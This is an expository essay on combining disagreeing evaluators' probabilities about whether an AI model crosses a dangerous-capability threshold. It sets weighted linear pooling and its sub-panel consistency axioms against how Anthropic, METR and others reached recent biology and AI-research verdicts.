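# Combining disagreeing evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities: weighted pools, ranked pools and their consistency axioms

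## Several evaluators and one capability threshold

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for one question into a single set of probabilities. A panel of climate scientists faces this problem when it has to give a government one figure, as does a jury whose members disagree about the facts of a case. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the best-known method, the weighted average, to work from 1961 and possibly to Laplace. The same problem arises in AI safety when several evaluators examine one AI model and disagree about whether it could help someone do catastrophic harm. The safety team needs a single judgement before it can choose the safeguards.

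An evaluator is a person, team, organisation or AI judge (a language model that grades another model's work) that reports on whether a model has a dangerous capability. A dangerous-capability evaluation is the testing behind such a report. The AI company Anthropic describes several such evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September. Specialists in chemical and biological defence tried to work out attack scenarios with the model's help, then rated its contribution from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could supply. Five biologists with doctorates, working with people skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans. Automated tests scored the model on set problems in virology and genetic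 sequence design.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines two such thresholds for biology. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. CB-1 calls for filters on the model's answers, controls on who may bypass them and security against theft of the model. CB-2 calls for protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses.

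### Why competent evaluators disagree

No test directly measures a model's ability to help build a weapon, so evaluators choose narrower tasks that stand in for it, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. But when asked to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by DNA synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. A laboratory that had run only the virology tasks and one that had run only the screening test could form opposite impressions, even if both had worked carefully. Anthropic doubts that the screening test is a good guide to whether the designs would work in reality, but another evaluator might not.

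Evaluators also differ in their access to the model. A developer can test a version without safeguards and see how earlier versions performed during training. Outsiders test the versions the developer gives them, which in Anthropic's case may be a version trained against harmful answers, a version without that training, or both. This matters because refusals lowered the model's performance on several of Anthropic's own tests, and the company took those scores from an earlier version without safeguards. An institute with access only to the released model would have recorded the refusals, which can look much like inability to an outside evaluator.

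Even with equal access, evaluators differ in the effort and skill they bring to elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Results also depend on the user. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others tended to carry the errors forward. Two of the chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0. Success on a task shows that the model can do it, but a model may also fail a task that it could do with better elicitation.

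Evaluators who agree on everything a model did can also disagree about whether it meets the threshold, because developers write thresholds in ordinary language, and terms like "significant help" don't specify how much help is enough. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because its phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could have meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities, as the company intended, or doubling the productivity of researchers. A model can meet the threshold under one reading but not the other, since twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 for a later model but rejected its verdict on automated research, and asked what higher score would have changed the decision on CB-2.

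Averaging cannot resolve a disagreement about wording. If D and E interpret "doubling" differently, their probabilities are for different events, and the average is not a meaningful estimate for either. A safety team has to settle the wording before asking for probabilities. When evaluators differ in their tests, access or elicitation, each may have evidence that the others lack, so it makes sense to combine their judgments. However, evaluators who ran the same tests may also have made the same mistakes.

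### Reports, panels and pools

The published results for Mythos 5.1 are mostly ratings, test scores and written verdicts, but pooling requires each evaluator to give a probability for every possible answer. The possible answers are called cells, and an evaluator's probabilities for them, which sum to one, form a report. Two nested thresholds make three cells: below the first threshold, between the two, and above the second.

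This division works only if any model above the second threshold is also above the first. That seems plausible for known and novel weapons, but the definitions do not guarantee it, because CB-1 concerns people with modest training and CB-2 concerns a well-funded team. The third cell is also needed for the theorem that singles out the weighted average, which does not apply to a single yes-or-no question, where each report is just one number.

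Suppose three evaluators have examined a model: the developer's own team (D), an outside laboratory (E) and a government institute (G). All figures in this example are invented.

| Evaluator | Weight | Below the first threshold | Between the two | Above the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, developer's team | 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| E, outside laboratory | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| G, government institute | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
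| Weighted linear pool | | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

D thinks it more likely than not that the model is below both thresholds. G gives that cell a probability of only 0.20, and gives the most dangerous cell eight times the probability that D does.

The panel is the set of evaluators whose reports the team combines, here D, E and G, and any part of it, such as D and E, is a sub-panel. A pool is a rule that turns a panel's reports into one set of probabilities. Many such rules exist. A cautious team could simply adopt the report of its most worried evaluator, or it could multiply probabilities where others would add them. The weighted linear pool averages the reports, after the team has assigned each evaluator a fixed positive number, its weight, for how much that evaluator counts relative to the others. In the notation of Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs,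 and Preferences*, the formula is

f(A) = Σ w(x) f(x) / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the evaluators x in panel A, f(x) is the report of evaluator x, w(x) is that evaluator's weight, and f(A) is the pooled report. Their paper belongs to economic theory and does not discuss AI. In it x may be a model, an expert or a piece of evidence, and reading x as an evaluator of dangerous capabilities is an application of their mathematics.

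In the example, D has weight 1 and E and G have weight 2 each, perhaps because D's members have a stake in the model's release. The weights sum to 5, so the pooled probability of the lowest cell is (1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.20) / 5 = 0.32. The same arithmetic gives 0.43 for the middle cell and 0.25 for the highest. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 10, 20 and 20 would produce the same pool. Equal weights would lower the probability of the highest cell from 0.25 to about 0.22, because D, the least worried evaluator, would count for more.

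Each evaluator keeps the same weight whatever the panel. Dietrich and List define linear pooling for one fixed group, with weights that sum to one and may be zero. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's function f is defined for every possible finite panel, and the weighted linear pool uses the same positive weights for all of them. If G withdraws, D's share of the total weight rises from a fifth to a third, but E still has twice D's weight, and the pool of the two is (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). A safety team might prefer to trust D less when no government institute is there to check D's work, but fixed weights don't allow this.

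The pooled result also does not show how much the evaluators disagreed. Three evaluators who all reported (0.32, 0.43, 0.25) would produce the same result as D, E and G, who clearly disagree. A team that keeps only the pooled numbers would miss this disagreement, which may mean that one evaluator found something the others missed.

Small probabilities are often easier to compare as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. For the cell above the second threshold, D's odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19; E's are 1 to 4, G's are 2 to 3, and the pool's are 1 to 3. E's probability is closer to D's (a gap of 0.15) than to G's (a gap of 0.20), but E is closer to G when compared by the ratio of their odds, since E's odds are nearly five times D's and G's are less than three times E's.

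### Why axioms are useful here

We could find out which pool works best for weather forecasters by comparing the combined forecasts with the actual weather over hundreds of days. Capability thresholds seldom allow such a check. CB-2 concerns what a team could do with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, and nobody can observe what the team could do in that world.

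Safeguards also make it harder to tell whether a model crossed the threshold. If a developer applies them and a year passes without an attack, the model may never have been dangerous, or the safeguards may have worked. Even for the lower threshold, Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes, and it treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities out of caution. Evaluators can build a track record on narrower questions whose answers can be checked, but it is uncertain whether skill on those questions carries over to judging the threshold.

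So a safety team has to judge a pool partly by how it behaves. An axiom is a general requirement on a pool that people can accept or reject before they know which pools meet it. For example, unanimity preservation requires that if D, E and G all submit the same report, the pooled report is that one. The weighted linear pool meets this requirement, but so does a rule that copies E's report and ignores the others, so this axiom alone does not narrow the choice much. Dietrich and List describe the general method as writing down several such requirements and finding out which pools satisfy them all. If several quite different pools do, the team needs a further axiom, and if none does, it has to give one up. This method lets people argue about one requirement at a time, which is easier than arguing about a complete formula. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi work this way, starting from axioms about how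 a panel's pooled report relates to those of its sub-panels.

Satisfying an axiom does not make a pool accurate. The pool of 0.32, 0.43 and 0.25 would satisfy unanimity preservation even if G's tests were faulty. Dietrich and List distinguish procedural grounds, on which the collective opinion should represent the members fairly, from epistemic grounds, on which it should reflect the evidence. They hold that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one. This should worry a safety team more than a committee of equals, because no evaluator has a right to influence the judgment of whether a model can help build a weapon. Procedure still matters when one of the evaluators is the developer. If everyone accepts a rule before the reports arrive, it is harder for the developer to read them and then treat the most reassuring evaluator as the most competent.

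## How threshold judgements are made today

The leading AI companies gather test scores, ratings and written opinions, and then judge whether the evidence as a whole puts the model above the threshold. A safety team that had adopted a pool would instead know, before any reports arrived, how much each would count.

### Who tests and who decides

Anthropic runs most of the tests on its models itself. It also engages outside evaluators, and it says in the Mythos 5.1 system card that their input contributes to its risk determinations and to the decision to launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two evaluators that tested that model. They are Frontier Design, which had run the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long technical tasks. Neither has a vote, since Anthropic makes the determination.

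Anthropic explains its verdicts on Mythos 5.1 at some length, but it does not name the people who reached them or mention whether any of them disagreed. It is more open about disagreement among the testers, and plots each expert reviewer's rating as a separate dot. It says which considerations mattered most, but gives no formula or numerical weights for combining the evidence.

OpenAI also combines its own tests with outside ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an internal test, Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. An outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety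 Advisory Group made recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in 2025, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approved the response to a dangerous model. Both frameworks assigned the decision to people and gave no pooling formula, though companies revise these documents often and the details may have changed.

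### Anthropic's biology verdicts

Anthropic largely avoids deciding whether its recent models cross the lower biology threshold, CB-1, because it applies the corresponding safeguards to them anyway, which makes an exact answer less important. Most of the argument is about the higher threshold, CB-2.

Mythos 5.1 did well on both automated tests that Anthropic considers relevant to CB-2. In the first, the model received measurements of some RNA sequences and had to predict the scores of others, then design new sequences that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics had already given this test to 57 human specialists. The model's predictions beat their 90th percentile, and one attempt beat the best of them. In the second test, the model had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge and reasoning, it outperformed a specialised protein model. Anthropic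 had set levels of "notable capability" in advance, and Mythos 5.1 passed the one for virus shells and the lower of two for RNA. But Anthropic regards both tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the capability that CB-2 describes.

The human evidence was more mixed. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a dangerous agent, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

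The crop-disease exercise, by contrast, is probably the strongest evidence in the card that the model was getting close to CB-2, because that threshold concerns replacing rare specialists. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. The specialists still had a modest advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed, such as a tradeoff between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

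Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, and gave four weaknesses as disqualifying:

- The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers found new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- It showed poor strategic judgement, accepting the user's framing and offering optimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, an error that takes familiarity with the field to catch.
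- Its technical estimates were badly calibrated, and some of its plans ignored limits on space or staff that the user had specified.

Better prompting helped somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty". One reason is that the experts had generally used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. If so, the experts' ratings would understate what the released model can do. But Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model and concluded that the experts' use of the earlier version only modestly reduced its confidence. Although it had not declared the threshold crossed, it also applied wider restrictions on biology research than it had for weaker models, which showed doubt that a yes-or-no verdict alone would have concealed.

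Three weeks later, Anthropic relied heavily on comparison with Mythos 5.1 to assess Opus 5.5. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses, so it again judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the same expanded safeguards. This is an efficient way to assess a stream of similar models, but the verdicts are not independent, because if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

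In November, Anthropic again decided that a model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from another expert exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But a team of specialists wrote the highest-rated submission, and no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic still found what it called "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a habit of overestimating how new a small variation was.

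Mowshowitz accepted this verdict because a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. He is less confident that the method will give warning when someone finds a way around the models' usual failures. Comparing each model with the previous one adds to this worry, because a company can have a good reason to keep the old verdict after each small improvement and still be wrong by the end of the series.

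### METR's evaluations of AI research ability

Anthropic has a separate threshold for the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

For Mythos 5.1, the most significant evidence on the first condition was staff experience. Staff had used the model extensively in their daily work before its release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. On the second condition, Anthropic's internal measures, many of which are too sensitive to publish, did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Automated research tasks used to count for more, but recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them, and Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1.

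METR also could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, even after testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June 2026 (METR, 2026). This may help explain why METR's next assessments relied so much on information from the developer.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research capability. It also used background knowledge of earlier models and another source it could not disclose. METR supplemented this with its own tests on three tasks, for which it had access to the model for ten working days and could see the model's reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than earlier public Claude models at Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest in training a small language model quickly, although METR thought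 Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for such tasks. The model performed below expert level on the two tasks that required more judgement, one in open-ended research and one in conceptual argument.

METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", though it expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably. The model was weaker at open-ended work in METR's tests, and the Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had found the same. But most of METR's other evidence came from Anthropic, so the agreement between the two organisations is weaker confirmation than if METR had collected all the evidence itself.

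METR was also answering a somewhat different question from Anthropic's. It stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and METR (2026) repeated this for Opus 5.5. In both system cards, Anthropic described the outside findings as consistent with its own determination. The findings were consistent, but a reader could easily think both evaluators had judged the same threshold, when only Anthropic had. To pool their views, a safety team would have to ask METR for its probability that the model meets Anthropic's definition.

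METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on the model's Speedrun performance and on what Anthropic had said in a questionnaire and an interview. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain about this. These observations date from 23 September, but METR published them on 9 November, four days after its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had seen much more internal information for that assessment, and refers readers to it for its broader view. The later publication therefore contained the older and less informed opinion, and a team that collected the latest report from each evaluator would have used the wrong one.

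Even with better access, METR's conclusions were still not easy to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also noted that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. METR drafted its shorter summaries, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text. The summaries show no sign that Anthropic changed a conclusion, but readers can't tell which sentences it edited.

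### Two disagreements and how they ended

The better documented of the two concerns an older model, Opus 4.6. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research in any field was very low. Its main evidence that the model lacked the necessary ability was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the surrounding tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Five people initially chose an answer above the lowest. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

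METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found significant problems with this argument. The survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 40% chance, because its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, and they might have felt some pressure to revise those answers. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also found that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's statement about all of them was inaccurate. Finally, METR pointed out that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could accelerate research dramatically while humans still set the overall direction.

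METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original risk report alone. By April, however, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field, and METR's own evaluations also suggested that it could not. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but maintained that Anthropic's evidence had been inadequate to show this. The two organisations resolved the smaller point about the survey by correspondence. Anthropic was expected to correct its statement, and METR dropped that objection from the updated review. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but it allowed the review to appear without redactions. METR wants to remove this right from future agreements.

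The main question here was settled over time, because Anthropic had already released the model and nothing bad had happened. A safety team deciding whether to release a new model can't wait for this kind of evidence.

The second disagreement is about whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic decided that it did not, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. According to him, METR's November assessment estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it looked for a sustained factor of 2.

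An estimate of 1.9 is just below 2. If it were the median of METR's uncertainty, with 3 as a realistic possibility, the probability of a true value above 2 could be close to one half. Reporting probabilities instead of a verdict of "not crossed" would show this. However, the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic counts only a lasting acceleration of AI progress that it can attribute to AI, so part of this dispute may again be about wording. Anthropic had already published its verdict when Mowshowitz objected, and nothing in its arrangement with METR required Anthropic to adopt METR's estimate.

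### Whether companies act on outside findings

An evaluator's influence also depends on what the company does with the findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

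The study found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure means that outsiders usually can't verify whether a finding had any effect. It doesn't estimate how often companies ignore outsiders, because a company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator who found it. Even the correction that METR obtained from Anthropic might not count, since it changed a document and not a model. For a safety team, an evaluator whose reports never change a decision has a weight of zero in practice, even if the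 company says it values external input.

### Implicit weights and the case for discussion

Anthropic publishes no weights, but some of its priorities can be inferred from its explanations. In the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1, strong automated results could not make up for the weaknesses that human testers found. A weighted linear pool would work differently, because it gives every evaluator a positive weight, so a sufficiently alarming report from any of them always raises the result.

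Anthropic's approach makes sense here because the tests measured different parts of one job. Replacing a leading specialist requires both designing sequences and exercising strategic judgement. Strength in one doesn't make up for lacking the other, so a team should not average the two scores. It could reasonably average several evaluators' probabilities that the model meets the threshold, provided each evaluator has looked at all the tests, because each would already have taken the missing abilities into account.

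Anthropic was more cautious with the expert ratings and emphasised that nobody had given a 4, which amounts to checking the highest rating. This differs from averaging, which can produce a rating that no expert chose. Two of the three chemistry experts gave ratings equivalent to a 3 and the other gave a 0, for an average of 2.

Anthropic seems to have ranked its staff's experience above formal tests when it assessed AI research. On an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Opus 5. Staff thought it was somewhat more useful for such work, and Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test. Anthropic may well have been right, since its employees know the work and had used both models, but they also work for the company that wants to release the model. In the invented example, the developer's team D had half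 the weight of each outside evaluator, whereas in this assessment the developer's staff came first.

Evaluators have good reason to discuss the evidence before anyone applies a formula. When Anthropic contacted the five employees who had given higher answers about Opus 4.6, it concluded that some had been forecasting an easier or different threshold. A formula would have averaged all the answers as if they addressed the same question. Discussion also lets an evaluator explain a decisive observation. If the chemist who gave a 0 had found an error that the other two missed, those two could check it and change their ratings. In an average, the 0 would only lower the result.

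The same survey shows how discussion can go wrong. Anthropic did not ask the people who gave reassuring answers whether they had misunderstood the question, so the follow-up could move the result in only one direction. It is also hard to tell from a discussion what evidence would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz complains that these assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. With a formula and a cutoff, anyone could work out how much more worried a given evaluator would have had to be to change the outcome.

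A company could use both discussion and pooling. Evaluators could first agree on the wording and examine each other's evidence, then submit their probabilities privately. The team could then pool these using weights fixed in advance. Discussion might spread one person's mistake to everyone else, so it would help to record probabilities before the discussion as well as after. The company could depart from the pooled figure if it gave a reason. Anthropic's survey needed only small changes to work this way. METR recommended that the survey let people answer with any percentage, and if Anthropic had also followed up with all 16 participants, it would have had 16 reports to combine.

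## Agreement between sub-panels and the weighted average

In the invented example, suppose that the safety team receives reports from D, the developer's team, and E, the outside laboratory, a month before it receives one from G, the government institute. If the pool of D and E supports stronger safeguards, and G's report supports them too, it would be odd for the pool of all three to count against them. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that a pool which avoids this result for every decision and every way of dividing a panel must be a weighted average with fixed weights, provided that the reports do not all lie on one line.

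### Agreement about options and reports on a segment

The requirement has a geometric form, the strict weighted averaging axiom. Take any two disjoint sub-panels A and B, meaning that no evaluator belongs to both. The pooled report of the joint panel must satisfy

f(A ∪ B) = λ f(A) + (1 − λ) f(B), with 0 < λ < 1,

where A ∪ B is everyone in A or B, and λ is A's share of the influence. The joint report therefore lies on the line segment between the two sub-panels' reports but never at either end, so both sub-panels always count for something. In the example, the pool of D and E is (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) and G's report is (0.20, 0.40, 0.40). Three fifths of the one plus two fifths of the other gives (0.32, 0.43, 0.25), the pool of all three. The axiom does not mention weights, and it allows λ to be different for every pair of sub-panels.

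Sub-panel consistency requires that if two disjoint sub-panels both find one option, such as applying stronger safeguards, at least as good as another, the joint panel does too. If one of the sub-panels also finds it strictly better, the joint panel must find it strictly better. Each panel compares options by their expected payoffs. An option has a payoff in each cell, and its expected payoff is the sum of these payoffs, weighted by the cell probabilities in the panel's pooled report.

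Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, stronger safeguards lose 4 units in the lowest cell, gain 1 in the middle cell and gain 6 in the highest. They are worth −1.75 on D's report, 0.5 on E's and 2 on G's. Since E and G both favour the safeguards, consistency requires that the pair favour them too, and the weighted linear pool of their reports gives a value of 1.25. For D and E together, the value is −0.25. That pair disagrees with G, so consistency does not determine whether the full panel favours the safeguards. The weighted linear pool of all three reports gives 0.65.

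A pool satisfies the strict weighted averaging axiom if and only if it satisfies sub-panel consistency (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, Theorem 5). It is easy to show that strict weighted averaging implies consistency. If the joint report is a mixture of the two sub-panels' reports, the joint panel's expected gain from any option is the same mixture of their expected gains. When neither gain is negative, the mixture is not negative either, and because both shares are positive, it is positive if either gain is.

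The other direction uses Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. For any three reports, either the third is a combination of the first two with nonnegative coefficients, or some set of payoffs has an expected value of at least zero under the first two and below zero under the third. Since each report sums to one, such a combination lies on the segment between the first two. So if the joint report lies off the segment between the sub-panels' reports, both sub-panels accept some option that the joint panel rejects.

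It is not always obvious which option that is. Suppose the team trusts E to recognise harmless models and G to recognise moderately dangerous ones. It takes E's 0.30 for the lowest cell and G's 0.40 for the middle cell, which leaves 0.30 for the highest. The result, (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), is not on the segment between their reports, although it looks like a fair compromise and each figure is within the range of E's and G's. The point on the segment with 0.30 in the highest cell has 0.25 in the lowest and 0.45 in the middle. A safeguard designed for known weapons might lose 4 units in the lowest cell, gain 3 in the middle cell and lose 0.5 in the highest, where it costs money without being strong enough. Its expected gain is 0.2 under both E's report and G's, but under the compromise report it has an expected loss of 0.15.

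A joint report at one end of the segment also fails. If the team copied E's report, the joint panel would, like E, be indifferent to a bet on the highest cell at a price of 0.20. But G, who gives that cell 0.40, would strictly favour the bet, so the panel would be indifferent to a bet that one member favours and neither opposes.

This argument depends on considering every possible set of payoffs. A team facing one fixed decision could use a pool far off the segment and never see a contradiction. The case for the axiom is therefore stronger when the same pooled report will guide several choices, such as which filters to apply, how tightly to secure the model and whom to exempt from the restrictions.

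The sub-panels also have to be disjoint. D and E together give the middle cell a probability of 0.45, and so do E and G, yet the full panel of three gives it 0.43. Both pairs would accept a bet on that cell at a price of 0.44, but the full panel would not. This is not a fault in the weighted average, because E, who gives the middle cell the highest probability, belongs to both pairs and is counted twice.

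### Earlier forms of the requirement

Economists had already reached this idea in several ways. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced it in 1982 as the extended Pareto condition. The ordinary Pareto condition is that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. The extended condition is that if two groups share a preference, the group formed by merging them should share it too. Using this condition, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi derive a form of utilitarianism in which a group ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

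*Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2003) combines past cases. A person ranks possible outcomes by plausibility, given a set of cases. The combination axiom requires that if two separate sets each support a ranking, both sets together support it too. With some further conditions, the axiom implies that each case gives each outcome a fixed amount of support, and that the person ranks the outcomes by their total support.

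*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) came closest to the problem of pooling reports. Its example is a physician who wants probabilities for the results of a treatment and has records of past patients, none exactly like the new one. Under the paper's concatenation axiom, the probabilities based on two databases joined together lie strictly between those based on each alone. The physician's probabilities must then be a weighted average over past patients, and Billot and colleagues interpret a patient's weight as similarity to the new one. They also observed that their axiom amounts to agreement between preferences, as in Theorem 5. The same case can appear in their databases several times and count each time, whereas Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi let each member of a panel appear only once, which suits evaluators because a laboratory cannot join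 the same panel twice.

None of these results determines how large the weights should be. Billot and colleagues regard this as an empirical question and would estimate similarity from past data. A safety team has few past answers to estimate from, so even if it accepts the axiom, it still has to set the weights, which is the harder part of the problem.

### Why the weights stay the same on every panel

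By Theorem 1, if the reports do not all lie on one line, a pool satisfies the strict weighted averaging axiom exactly when there are positive weights w(x) such that every panel's pooled report is the weighted average of its members' reports. The weights are unique apart from their scale. They are fixed even though the axiom lets λ vary freely, because the same panel can be divided in several ways and every division has to lead to the same joint report.

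Since the three probabilities in a report sum to one, every report is a point on a plane, and D, E and G are the corners of a triangle. The pool of D and E lies on the side that joins them, and the pool of all three must lie on the segment from that point to G. The team could also have pooled E and G first, so the pool of all three must also lie on the segment from the pool of E and G to D. Two different lines cross at most once, so the two pairwise pools determine the pool of the whole panel.

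This makes it possible to recover a team's weights even if it has never written them down. Suppose the team has only decided that pooling D and E should give (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) and pooling E and G should give (0.25, 0.45, 0.30). In the lowest cell, 0.40 is one third of the way from E's 0.30 to D's 0.60, so E has twice D's weight. The E–G pool is halfway between their reports, so E and G have equal weights. Setting D's weight to 1 gives weights of 1, 2 and 2 for D, E and G, as before. The two decisions therefore commit the team to (0.32, 0.43, 0.25) for the full panel and about (0.33, 0.38, 0.28) for D and G, a pair it may never have considered.

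Let λ be D's share in the pair D and E, and let μ be the pair's combined share when G joins. D's final share is μλ and E's is μ(1 − λ). The ratio between them is λ/(1 − λ), because μ cancels. D and E therefore keep the same relative weight regardless of who the third evaluator is or how much influence that evaluator has.

A team might not want this. It might give E twice D's influence for safety when G is absent, but weight D and G equally when only those two report, giving (0.40, 0.375, 0.225). If it keeps its other two pairwise pools, no report for the full panel can satisfy the axiom. Those two pools still lead to 0.25 for the highest cell, but E gives that cell 0.20 and D and G together now give it 0.225, so the full panel would assign it a higher probability than either of its parts does. The strict axiom therefore rules out making D's weight relative to E's depend on whether G is present.

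Relative weights must be consistent in the same way as exchange rates. If one unit of E's influence is worth two of D's, and G's is worth the same as E's, then G's must also be worth two of D's. With currencies, a mismatch would let someone profit by trading in a circle. Baucells and Shapley (2008) found in *Multiperson utility* that the extended Pareto condition imposes this "no arbitrage" condition on comparisons between people. For n people, under some further conditions, they derive all the relative weights from n − 1 pairs that link everyone. A safety team could use this to set weights for ten evaluators with nine pairwise judgements, and use a tenth to check their consistency.

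For larger panels, the proof adds one evaluator at a time. A panel of four can be split into one evaluator and the other three in four ways. Each split places the joint report on a line between two known points, so the joint report is usually the single point where two of these lines cross. If all the panel's reports lie on one line, the proof adds an outside evaluator whose report is not on it, finds the pool of the larger panel and works back to the original one. When two evaluators give identical reports, any mixture of the two is the same report, so their relative weights can't be inferred from it. The proof finds these weights by comparing both evaluators with a third. Wang (2019), a comment on *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* published under the same title, strengthened the earlier paper's result to cover cases that lead to identical probabilities.

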